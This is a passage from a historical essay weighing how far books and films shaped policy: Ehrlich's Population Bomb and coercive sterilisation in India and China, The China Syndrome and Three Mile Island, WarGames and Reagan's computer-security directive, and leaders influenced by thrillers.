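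Ehrlich's critics have sometimes been careless too. In *Department of They Just Don't Get It*, Klein (2009) writes that *The Population Bomb* predicted exhausted resources, exponential population growth and falling living standards, and that none of this came true. But world population grew by more than 3 billion between 1968 and 2009. A fairer summary is that Ehrlich correctly expected large population growth but was wrong about its consequences.

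### Population control before 1968

Desrochers, a geographer at the University of Toronto, describes Ehrlich's book as only the latest in a long line of similar works. Ehrlich's publisher credited the title to a pamphlet, also called "The Population Bomb", that the Hugh Moore Fund, a private campaign group, first issued in 1954. By 1968 the fund had distributed more than two million copies, about as many as Ehrlich's book would sell by 1971.

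Population programmes also had funding before the book appeared. According to *The Population Control Holocaust*, a very hostile account in The New Atlantis, private organisations ran most American programmes until the mid-1960s with money from the Rockefeller, Ford and Milbank foundations. The federal government then took a larger part. By Ehrlich's figures, federal agencies spent $33 million on birth control in 1967 and planned to spend $56 million in 1968. The World Bank made its first population loan, to Jamaica, in 1970 under Robert McNamara, who had become its president a month before the book appeared and made population one of its priorities.

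From 1965 to 1967 President Lyndon Johnson used food aid to put pressure on India, releasing wheat in small instalments instead of making long commitments. This became known as the "short tether" policy. He wanted India to invest more in farming, and he resented its criticism of the war in Vietnam. He also wanted a more vigorous family planning programme, and held back grain in 1966 to get one. His aide Joseph Califano recalled him refusing to "piss away foreign aid" on countries that would not deal with their population growth. In 1968 Ehrlich regretted that Latin American complaints of such pressure from Washington were untrue. He seems not to have known how hard Johnson had pressed India.

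India started its family planning programme itself, in 1951. In 1966 the government created a separate family planning department and gave the states numerical targets for sterilisations and contraceptive loops. Officials paid people who accepted either. Ehrlich found the results depressing, citing a report that one team responsible for 59,000 people had performed 47 vasectomies in ten months. Chandrasekhar made his proposal against this background. Ehrlich learned of it from the news, so on compulsory sterilisation India influenced the book rather than the other way round.

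### India's sterilisation drive

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. In April 1976 the government announced a national population policy that tied part of the states' funding to their family planning results and let them pass compulsory sterilisation laws. Maharashtra's legislature passed such a bill, but it never took effect.

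Officials hardly needed a law to coerce people into sterilisation. They gave teachers, police officers and clerks sterilisation quotas and withheld pay from those who fell short. Demsas (2026) notes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the authorities sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. In November 1976 police surrounded Uttawar, a mostly Muslim village near Delhi, and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilised many of them.

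After the emergency, a commission under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice, collected the official figures. The government had aimed for about 2.5 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and reported 2.6 million. For 1976–77 it set a target of 4.3 million and reported 8.1 million. The commission also recorded 1,774 deaths attributed to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. Both counts are probably too low, since they depended on families coming forward. The sterilisation totals may be too high, because officials who faced penalties had good reason to inflate them.

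At the next election, in March 1977, Gandhi's Congress party won 154 seats, down from 352 in 1971. It did well in the south but won nothing in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two large northern states where the sterilisation campaign had been harsh. Sterilisation was not the only reason for the defeat, since voters also objected to censorship, arrests and slum clearances. The new government renamed the programme "family welfare", and sterilisations fell to under a million the next year, as the campaign had set back even voluntary birth control.

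Several writers connect these policies to Ehrlich. Smithsonian magazine, in a subtitle, says the book "triggered a wave of repression around the world". Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes more cautiously that Ehrlich's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. Demsas, responding to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that passed quickly over the book, observes that the famine never came but the policies Ehrlich had advocated did. This is accurate, and his admirers ought to face it, but it shows only that a later policy resembled his proposal, not that he caused it. Chandrasekhar's earlier proposal resembles that policy just as closely.

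In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly blames an international movement of foundations, aid agencies, UN bodies and national officials who had spent two decades setting targets, paying for operations and treating poor people's fertility as a problem for experts to manage. Indian leaders were members of this movement, not just its victims. Its members' conduct during and after the emergency supports Connelly's account. McNamara visited India in November 1976, at the height of the drive, and praised the government's political will. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first population award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's one-child policy.

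Connelly's explanation fits the order of events better than one that starts with the book's publication in 1968. India already had the targets, the payments and the idea of compulsion by then. Until the emergency, it lacked a government able to ignore courts, newspapers and voters. The drive would very likely have happened even if Ehrlich had never written the book.

Ehrlich's warnings may still have had a smaller effect. Millions of Americans read or heard from a Stanford scientist that voluntary family planning had failed and that India might be past saving. This probably made coercion abroad easier to tolerate, but nobody has measured the effect. Congress created a national family planning programme in 1970, when Ehrlich was at his most famous, but it offered voluntary services, the approach he had dismissed as useless for controlling population. Congress never adopted the taxes on children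 he had proposed.

### China's one-child policy

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the policy's scientific origins in *Just One Child* (2008). Her central figure is Song Jian, an expert in missile guidance. Song visited Europe in 1978 and met Geert Jan Olsder, a Dutch mathematician who had applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, to birth rates. Olsder's work grew out of interest in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to argue that growth in population and industry would overshoot the planet's resources and end in collapse.

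Back in Beijing, Song and his colleagues projected China's population at different birth rates. At three children per woman, the population would pass 4 billion by 2080. If every couple soon stopped at one, it would peak early in the 21st century, then decline. The calculations were sound, but the highest projection was a poor guide because Chinese women were already having fewer than three children, down from almost six in 1970. In September 1980, the Communist Party published an open letter asking couples to have only one child.

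Greenhalgh argues that Song's projections persuaded leaders to ask nearly everybody at once to have only one child. The projections may have made the policy stricter and quicker, but they did not start it. Officials had begun to promote one-child families in January 1979, almost a year before Song presented his results, and senior leaders already thought that population growth threatened their economic plans.

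Ehrlich's connection to the Chinese policy is even less direct. Song later wrote of his excitement at European studies of this kind, and gave as an example *A Blueprint for Survival*, a 1972 British manifesto that proposed cutting Britain's population by almost half. Ehrlich had helped to create the readership for such works, but the model behind *The Limits to Growth* came out of research on industrial systems and did not depend on him. His book and Song's sources look more like products of the same alarm than like cause and effect. The results in China were worse than in India. In 1983 alone, the Chinese authorities recorded more than 20 million sterilisations.

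### Ehrlich's wager

Ehrlich considered that he might be wrong. In a two-page final chapter, he proposed a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a mistaken believer loses nothing. He wrote that action would save the world if he was right, and that even if he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts".

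The bet looks safe only because Ehrlich left out the harm his measures would do. Police took men to be sterilised, and those men were worse off for it. Triage could have killed far more people. If Washington had classed India as hopeless during the drought of 1966 and withheld the nine million tons of wheat it sent that year, it might well have caused a famine on the scale Ehrlich feared, and the deaths would have looked like proof that he was right.

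The error in timing mattered most here. A government that expects disaster within ten years has little reason to rely on schools, clinics and other measures that take a generation to work, and compulsion can seem like the only thing fast enough. Ehrlich made this argument when he wrote that the time for "sugarcoated solutions" had gone. Yet the slow measures brought about much of the worldwide fall in births. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*, Ehrlich himself attributed the fall to women's education, new jobs for women, access to contraception and the rising cost of large families.

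## Did The China Syndrome or Three Mile Island turn Americans against nuclear power?

*The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident at a nuclear plant, opened on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The accident turned some Americans against building more reactors, though opposition to having one nearby had been growing for years. Nobody can say how much the film added. Neither the film nor the accident can have started the collapse in reactor orders, which began in 1974.

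### What went wrong in the film and at Three Mile Island

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and without a steady supply of cooling water its fuel can melt. Engineers in the 1960s joked that the melted fuel would burn through the floor and keep going to China, which gave the film its title.

In the film, a television reporter (Jane Fonda) and her cameraman (Michael Douglas) are visiting a California nuclear plant when a faulty relay sets off a shutdown. The pen on a chart recorder has stuck, so the operators think the reactor holds too much water and let some out. By the time they notice the mistake, the core is almost uncovered. They save it, but the shift supervisor (Jack Lemmon) later finds that a contractor has faked the X-rays of welds on a pump support. When the utility ignores him, he seizes the control room, and police shoot him dead.

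*N-Plant Gone Haywire* (Gillette, 1979) showed that the film's writers borrowed much of this from real incidents. Three engineers who had resigned from General Electric to campaign against nuclear power advised the writers. In 1970 a recorder stuck at the Dresden plant near Chicago and the operators put in too much water, whereas the film's operators let the water get too low. In 1975 a workman with a candle started a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that made it hard to keep a reactor supplied with water. Boston Edison had paid a $12,000 fine because a contractor's employee falsified weld inspections, although investigators found nothing wrong with the welds.

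The accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning, when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the pressurizer, a connected tank whose water level the operators were watching. They saw the high level, concluded that the system was too full and cut the emergency flow. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. About half the core melted, as engineers learned when they looked inside years later, but the steel vessel around it held.

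In both the film and the accident, the operators believed they had too much water when they had too little. The close match was partly luck, since the writers had reversed the Dresden error, presumably for the plot. But their research had led them to a real danger, that misleading instruments could cause trained operators to turn a small fault into a large one. This had nearly happened in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

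*The China Syndrome* greatly overstated the likely harm from a nuclear accident. In the film, an expert warns that a meltdown could ruin "an area the size of Pennsylvania", a comparison that comes from a 1960s government study of the worst conceivable accident. The radiation released at Three Mile Island gave the two million people living around the plant a smaller average dose than a chest X-ray would. Before the accident, Gillette wrote that the film portrayed real possibilities but gave no sense of how likely a serious accident was.

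Official estimates of that probability were not very good either. A 1975 government study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by March 1979, so by that estimate the chance of even one such accident by then was about 1 in 40. One accident is not much evidence, but it suggests the estimate was too low.

### The industry's attacks on the film

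Nuclear companies and their supporters attacked the film as soon as it appeared. According to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history of the accident, they sent information packets to news organisations, and one utility executive said the film had "no scientific credibility". About a week before the accident, the Carolina Power and Light Company criticised the plot in a newsletter, which The Sun's *Truth Is Stranger* later reprinted. The company wrote that a worried employee could simply telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, and even call collect. It added that automatic systems would have restored the water in the film's accident without any action by the operators. If the fuel did melt through the floor, the company wrote, it would solidify underground, causing no deaths or injuries but leaving "a costly cleanup job".

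The company was close to right about the consequences. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, and the cleanup took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. But the company's argument about automatic systems depended on the operators leaving them alone. The automatic pumps did start, and the core would probably have survived if the crew had done nothing for a few hours.

Engineers who watched the film with Gillette were also too confident. One, from Southern California Edison, estimated that a large meltdown would take at least 60 hours. Half the core at Three Mile Island melted in about four hours, although it stayed inside the reactor vessel. A Harrisburg newspaper, *The Patriot*, printed the article on 29 March, the second day of the accident.

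### Polls before and after the accident

*Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) collected 228 surveys for the Department of Energy. The most useful come from two firms that each repeated one question for years. One of them, Cambridge Reports, asked, "Do you favor or oppose the construction of more nuclear power plants?"

| Cambridge survey | Favour | Oppose | Unsure |
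|---|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| March 1979, before the accident | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| June 1979 | 39% | 44% | 16% |
| September 1979 | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| September 1980 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| June 1981 | 44% | 42% | 14% |

Louis Harris and Associates asked almost the same question and got similar results. In its polls, average opposition rose from 26 percent before the accident to 42 percent afterwards, while support fell from about 57 to 49 percent. Opposition rose more than support fell because many undecided people turned against new plants. Women's opinions changed more than men's and did not change back, while men's returned almost to their earlier levels.

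Whether opinion was already turning against nuclear power before the accident depends on the period. Rankin and colleagues found no significant trend in either series from the mid-1970s to the accident. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports growing opposition in the months before it. Both can be right, because support in the Cambridge polls was about as high in March 1979 as in early 1976 but had fallen eight points since September 1977.

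The trend is much clearer for plants near people's homes. In 1971, 57 percent of Americans said a new nuclear plant in their area would be all right with them. The figure was 43 percent by August 1978 and 28 percent by 1980. About half of the fall came before either the film or the accident.

Answers also depended heavily on wording. Resources for the Future compared twelve questions that linked new plants with safety, and found that the amount of reassurance in the question could change opposition by 40 percentage points. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the public approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only about a quarter or fewer would have objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. Support for permanently closing every plant never exceeded 25 percent in these surveys. In 1980 voters in Maine,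 Missouri and South Dakota rejected measures to restrict nuclear power severely, while voters in Oregon passed one.

Opponents of new plants outnumbered supporters for most of the 1980s, especially after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but opinion later changed. Gallup found 62 percent of Americans in favour of using nuclear energy as one source of electricity in 2010, 44 percent in 2016 and 61 percent in 2025.

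### Why the film's effect can't be isolated

To measure the film's own effect, researchers would have had to compare viewers with non-viewers after its release on 16 March 1979 and before the accident on 28 March. Nobody seems to have done so. Rankin and colleagues break opinion down by sex, age, education, income, occupation and region, but not by whether people had seen the film.

After 28 March the comparison would have meant little. As Krämer's *The Politics of Independence* describes, reporters used the film's title, story and images to explain the accident, so people who hadn't seen the film learned what a "China syndrome" was. The *New York Post* predicted on 30 March that many people would go to the cinema for information about nuclear safety. Those who went were probably more worried than those who stayed at home. That autumn Fonda and her husband, the politician Tom Hayden, toured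 52 cities, using nuclear power as their main example of why the public should control big corporations.

The size of the audience puts a rough limit on the film's direct effect. The film earned about $52 million in the United States, which at 1979 prices means roughly 20 million tickets in a country of 225 million people. If it had turned one viewer in five against new reactors, national opinion would have moved by about two percentage points. By contrast, 96 percent of the public had heard or read about the accident. The film may still have mattered more than this suggests, by giving journalists a frightening way to describe the accident. It had found an audience without the accident's help, earning more within two weeks than any previous Columbia film released outside a holiday period.

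Polls abroad show that reactions to news of the accident varied by country. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that opposition to nuclear power rose sharply in Canada and Sweden, changed very little in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, fell in France.

The accident also changed how people judged the film. A student reviewer in The Dickinsonian, the newspaper of a college near Harrisburg, called it "phenomenally accurate", though the film was no more accurate after the accident than before. Viewers had good reason to think a meltdown more likely, because one had just happened. They had no new reason to believe in murderous contractors or a ruined Pennsylvania, and the small release of radiation was evidence against the second. Time's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Nightmare* made roughly this distinction, calling the film's portrait of industry officials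 an unfair caricature while accepting that its premise would no longer seem far-fetched. Most viewers probably didn't separate the film's claims so carefully. Some of the film's new authority came from its research, but much of the rest came from two coincidences, the timing of its release and its mention of Pennsylvania.

### The collapse in reactor orders

Reactor orders in the United States fell sharply before *The China Syndrome* came out in 1979. According to Walker's figures, utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 from 1975 to 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. In March 1978, a year before the film, *Business Week* warned that the industry might "collapse altogether". The journalist Stephen Dubner and the economist Steven Levitt suggested in 2007 that the film had helped to keep the country burning fossil fuels, and wrote of "the unintended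 consequences of Jane Fonda" (quoted in War Resisters League's *Classic Revisited*), but the industry's decline began too early for the film to have caused it.

The 1973 oil embargo hurt nuclear power, though industry executives had expected it to help. It raised utilities' fuel bills and worsened inflation, which pushed up interest rates just as a recession cut demand for electricity. Utilities had planned for demand to grow by 7 percent a year, which would double it in the roughly ten years it took to build a reactor. Actual growth was closer to 3 percent, a rate that raises demand by only about a third in ten years and makes many of the planned reactors unnecessary.

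High interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than coal plants because nuclear plants cost more to build. A utility that borrows $100 million a year for ten years owes about $1.3 billion at the end if the interest rate is 6 percent, but about $2 billion if it is 15 percent. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they had planned or begun, and cancelled nine.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. The other 60 percent came afterwards, so the accident could still have done considerable damage. The American fleet grew from about 70 reactors in 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered years before, although Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted its growth. They also start from the goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, but the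 Department of Energy had already cut its forecast in 1978 to 500 at most, and perhaps only 200.

The accident's clearest policy effect was on regulation. President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, that reported in October 1979. It blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a regulator too preoccupied with equipment, and called for fundamental changes at the NRC and in the industry. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It then required better training, clearer control panels, new instruments and evacuation plans for the ten miles around each plant. These changes addressed the causes of the accident and would very likely have followed even if Columbia had never made The China Syndrome.

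The new rules also made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete. On Long Island, local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant, and its owner abandoned the plant after spending nearly $6 billion and never ran it commercially. Without the accident, utilities would probably have completed some of the plants they abandoned in the 1980s. It seems much less likely that they would have quickly returned to ordering plants at the 1973 rate, because they already had more capacity on the way than they needed.

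The accident did not damage Three Mile Island's other reactor. It restarted in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, closed in 2019 with 15 years left on its licence. Its owner had been losing money on it, mainly because natural gas was cheap. In 2024 Microsoft needed electricity for its data centres and agreed to buy the reactor's output so that the reactor could reopen.

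## Did WarGames and other thrillers lead leaders to act?

*WarGames* very probably led Ronald Reagan to ask his top general whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers, and the question may have hastened a presidential directive on computer security. But intelligence officials were already working on the problem before the film opened in June 1983. The directive also suited the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, because the agency wanted a larger role. Two later leaders, US president Bill Clinton and British health secretary Matt Hancock, also drew on thrillers when making decisions, but their governments had already started working on the problems those thrillers raised.

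### From Camp David to a directive

The usual account comes from *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Kaplan (2016), which draws on interviews and papers from the Reagan Library. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting with members of Congress about nuclear arms talks, he put down his index cards and described the plot in detail. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

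Documents confirm the beginning and end of this story. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), a log of his movements, lists the screening and a Wednesday meeting with congressional leaders about arms talks, but not what anyone said. Reagan wrote about the meeting in his own diary but mentioned neither the film nor a question to Vessey. The accounts of the question and the reply come from interviews Kaplan conducted some thirty years later.

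Other sources give the story some support. Lou Cannon's 1991 biography of Reagan also describes him retelling the plot to members of Congress. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who watched the film with the Reagans, recalls that Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the hero uses the ring top of a soda can to get a free call from a payphone. Someone may later have credited the president with his wife's question, though both of them could easily have asked it.

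In The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*, Parkes, who wrote *WarGames* with Lawrence Lasker, recalls learning of the film's link to policy only when Kaplan interviewed him. The story of that link is more credible than Meyer's claims for *The Day After* because it did not start with the film's writers.

The surviving papers show how the directive was drafted, but not that the film prompted it. The file for the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft and a covering note from September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening, and worked from a draft that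 the NSA had prepared. The note records that adding computers changed the scope significantly and that the NSA's role was controversial, but it does not mention *WarGames* or Vessey.

Reagan's question may be why the draft included computers, but the CIA's deputy director soon had them removed, according to CIA (1983) correspondence. In February 1984 the NSA produced a new draft with "all the things we were against in the earlier version". That April the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency urged the defense secretary not to accept a supposedly final draft, according to a CIA (1984) memorandum. The CIA would have found it harder to remove computers if everyone had understood the directive as the president's response to a film about computers.

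Some of the work had also begun too early for the film to have caused it. The CIA's *Reports on Computer Security for SCI-Handling Systems* (1985) dates the CIA director's computer security project to April 1983. A memorandum from the same month (CIA, 1983) records that an official agreed the intelligence agencies needed a better policy.

### Willis Ware and the NSA

Vessey could reply within a week because experts had been studying the question for years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of RAND's computer science department, warned about the ARPAnet, the Pentagon network that preceded the internet. He wrote that once many users could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could browse its files, including secret ones. In 1970 a Defense Department task force led by Ware reached similar conclusions.

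The Pentagon was already working on computer security before *WarGames* opened. It set up a Computer Security Center inside the NSA in 1981, so Kaplan goes too far when he writes that Ware's warnings "went unheeded for decades". The centre published standards for judging the security of computers in August 1983, ten weeks after the film opened, which was too soon for its staff to have developed them in response. That November the NSA's director told employees in a memorandum (NSA, 1983) that the "recent wave of publicity" made it a good time to reaffirm his commitment to the work.

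Ware also helped with the film. Lasker and Parkes wanted their hero to dial into a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile and bomber attacks, but weren't sure this was plausible. Lasker lived near RAND and arranged to meet Ware. Ware told them that the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but some officers left a port open so they could work from home on weekends.

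Vessey's staff passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former NSA analyst who was a longtime friend of Ware. Latham knew that the NSA had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that those countries could do the same to the United States. But he and the film's writers had both learned about the danger partly from Ware, so his reply was not a fully independent check on the film.

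The government would probably have issued some directive on computer security in the mid-1980s without *WarGames*. The film may have brought it forward by some months, or helped the NSA win the argument about including computers, but the papers don't show that it did either.

### What the directive did, and how Congress reversed it

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (NSDD-145, 1984) warned that foreign nations were extensively using technology to exploit electronic systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. The directive set up a steering group of cabinet members and a committee of government agencies. It made the NSA's director the "national manager" for computer security, with the power to approve standards and test government systems for weaknesses. It covered classified information, as well as unclassified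 information whose loss could harm national security.

Under the directive, the government was to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies, and the NSA needed permission to examine another agency's facilities. Kaplan overstates its reach when he writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including those of businesses and individuals. Earlier drafts went further than the final directive. In the CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, officials warned that one draft would take away agencies' right to buy their own computers and word processors. They also questioned whether a military agency could legally take on so much civilian work.

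Many in Congress shared that doubt. Its auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were fairly positive at first. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), GAO welcomed the directive as a step towards a common policy. Then in October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Officials also visited companies that sold access to electronic databases and asked about their foreign customers. This alarmed librarians and businesses as well as civil libertarians.

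Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, promoted the bill that became the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act gave the Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards responsibility for unclassified federal computers and left the NSA with classified ones and an advisory role. Johnson (1999) writes in the NSA's internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, that the hearings revealed the agency's huge technical lead but could not overcome congressional distrust. *WarGames* may have contributed to the NSA's new powers over civilian computers, but Congress took most of them away little more than three years after the agency received them.

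### Film clips and the first federal hacking law

In September 1983 Dan Glickman, who chaired a House subcommittee, opened a hearing on computer security by showing about four minutes of *WarGames*. One witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old from Milwaukee. He belonged to the 414s, a group of young hackers who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and a New York cancer hospital.

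In October 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime as part of a large crime bill. The law made it a crime to use a computer without authorisation to obtain national defence secrets or financial records, or to interfere with government machines. The House committee's report on the bill cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial and enter other systems. Congress broadened the law in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law against hacking.

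New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) traces the law to Reagan's question to Vessey. The film seems more likely to have influenced the law through the hearings, since lawmakers saw it and then heard from a real teenage hacker. They could also draw on a federal computer crime bill that Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced in 1977 and a state law that Florida had passed in 1978. As with *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island, the real break-ins resembled the film so closely that it is hard to separate their effects. But Congress would very likely have passed a similar law within a few years because of the break-ins alone.

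### What was plausible in the film

The hero of *WarGames* programs his computer to dial every number in an area and note which ones a machine answers. He is looking for a games company's computer but reaches one at NORAD, and gets in by guessing that the password is the name of the designer's dead son. Real hackers also dialled numbers in bulk and guessed passwords.

The hero then starts a game called "Global Thermonuclear War", and NORAD's screens show what looks like a Soviet attack. This was plausible too, because in November 1979 data from a training exercise appeared on NORAD's live displays as a large missile attack. The following June, a computer part caused another false alarm. The part cost 46 cents, according to Rogoway's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Both times, officers checked the warnings against other sensors and found no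 attack.

The least realistic idea in WarGames was that a computer could launch missiles. In the film, the military gives it control after many launch officers fail to turn their keys during a test. In reality, officers had to authenticate an order and turn their keys together, and NORAD did not command the missiles. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, told the film's writers that the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by taking humans out of the loop. He also told them that he slept well knowing he was in charge.

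"Could something like this really happen?" therefore combined two questions. Someone might well have broken into a military computer, but a teenager could not have started a nuclear war that way. Latham answered the first question, and the published text of NSDD-145 deals only with information security. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, claims in MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, the government put more humans in the loop and the world became safer, but nothing in the directive supports this.

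### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, a man in New York releases a genetically engineered virus that attacks the brain and makes its victims chew their own flesh. Preston had interviewed weapons scientists and government officials, and he described real biological weapons programmes alongside the invented plot.

Clinton read the novel in early 1998 and asked intelligence experts to judge how credible it was. *The New York Times* reported this the same year, so this evidence was recorded closer to the event than the evidence for Reagan's question to Vessey. In April 1998 a group of scientists, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, met Clinton and recommended stockpiling vaccines and drugs. Clinton announced on 22 May that the government would do so, and Congress provided $51 million for the first year. In January 1999 he told the *Times*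 it was "highly likely" that terrorists would attack or threaten the United States with chemical or biological weapons within a few years.

Much of this was under way before Clinton read the novel. In 1995 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, and Iraq admitted to making biological weapons. Congress voted in 1996 to train emergency workers in large American cities. The Pentagon announced in December 1997 that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. Lederberg had been warning officials about biological weapons since the 1960s. The novel may have made Clinton more interested and the stockpile somewhat larger or earlier, but his government would probably have built one anyway.

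The stockpile would have done little against Preston's virus, which had no vaccine or cure. It was much better suited to anthrax, and officials drew on it after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. Clinton's advisers had responded to an exaggerated scenario with a sensible precaution against a more ordinary danger.

### Hancock and *Contagion*

Matt Hancock, then the UK health secretary, told the radio station LBC in February 2021 that the 2011 film *Contagion* had influenced his planning for Covid-19 vaccines, though it was not his main source of advice. In the film, a new virus kills millions, and the US government rations the first vaccine by drawing birthdays in a lottery. Hancock had noticed that the greatest stress in the film came after scientists had made the vaccine, with "a huge row about the order of priority". So he insisted on ordering enough doses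 for every adult and asked early for advice on who should go first.

In May 2020 the British government announced an agreement for 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine. According to Hancock, officials had first proposed 30 million. At two doses per person, the smaller order would have covered 15 million people and the larger one 50 million, close to the whole adult population. If the film helped to persuade him, it may have greatly increased the size of the order.

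But Hancock gave this account when the vaccine programme was his greatest success, so he had good reason to stress his foresight. The government had already set up a Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. An expert committee had advised ministers on vaccination since the 1960s and published its first priority list for Covid-19 that June. Other governments ordered on a similar scale. The United States secured 300 million doses of the same vaccine within days of the British announcement, and the European Union ordered 300 million in August. Britain would probably have bought enough for most adults anyway, though perhaps later and with lower priority for delivery.

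### Why these stories led to work for officials

All three leaders came away from the story with a specific question. Reagan and Clinton asked whether what they had seen or read about could happen, and Hancock wanted to know how many doses to buy. An official can answer such questions in a memo, but a leader's feeling is harder to hand to staff. When Reagan watched *The Day After* that October, he recorded that it left him depressed but noted no question for his staff.

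Each leader also had people who could answer his questions and knew what they wanted done. Latham could draw on the NSA's expertise, Lederberg's group favoured a stockpile, and Hancock's officials were already negotiating with manufacturers. Joe Biden, who reportedly watched a *Mission: Impossible* film before his 2023 order on AI, may be a similar case. The film theorist Joel Black and the social scientist David Kirby have treated *WarGames* as an example of film-makers frightening people into action. Kirby, who calls this "The WarGames Effect", found that many scientists advise on films hoping to win support for their causes.

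This readiness allows a quick response, but it can also bias the answer. Latham, a former NSA analyst, told the president that computers were vulnerable, and the NSA stood to gain power if they were. Thomas Monath, one of the scientists who met Clinton in April 1998, worked for a company that developed vaccines. Both men may have given sound advice, and Latham's has held up very well. But a leader who has just seen a frightening film will find it hard to notice when an adviser has an interest in confirming its story.

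## What did The Day After do to its audience?

*The Day After* briefly made Americans think and worry more about nuclear war, but it changed very few opinions on what to do about it. Support for a nuclear freeze was about as high after the broadcast as before. Some of the extra worry came from weeks of publicity, which also reached people who never watched the film. The panic that psychiatrists and officials had prepared for did not happen.

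### Making the film

Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who thought of the film after seeing *The China Syndrome*, wanted to show what nuclear war would do to ordinary people rather than how presidents and generals would handle it. He insisted that the film took no political position. "It is a movie that says nuclear war is horrible," he said in an interview quoted in The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023).

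The people he hired were less neutral. According to Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, the scriptwriter, Edward Hume, sympathised with disarmament and took the job partly because Reagan's defence policy disturbed him. His research material included *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell's bestseller against nuclear weapons, and a film by Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that campaigned against the arms race. But it also included two government publications on the effects of nuclear weapons, which were among the best public sources on the subject.

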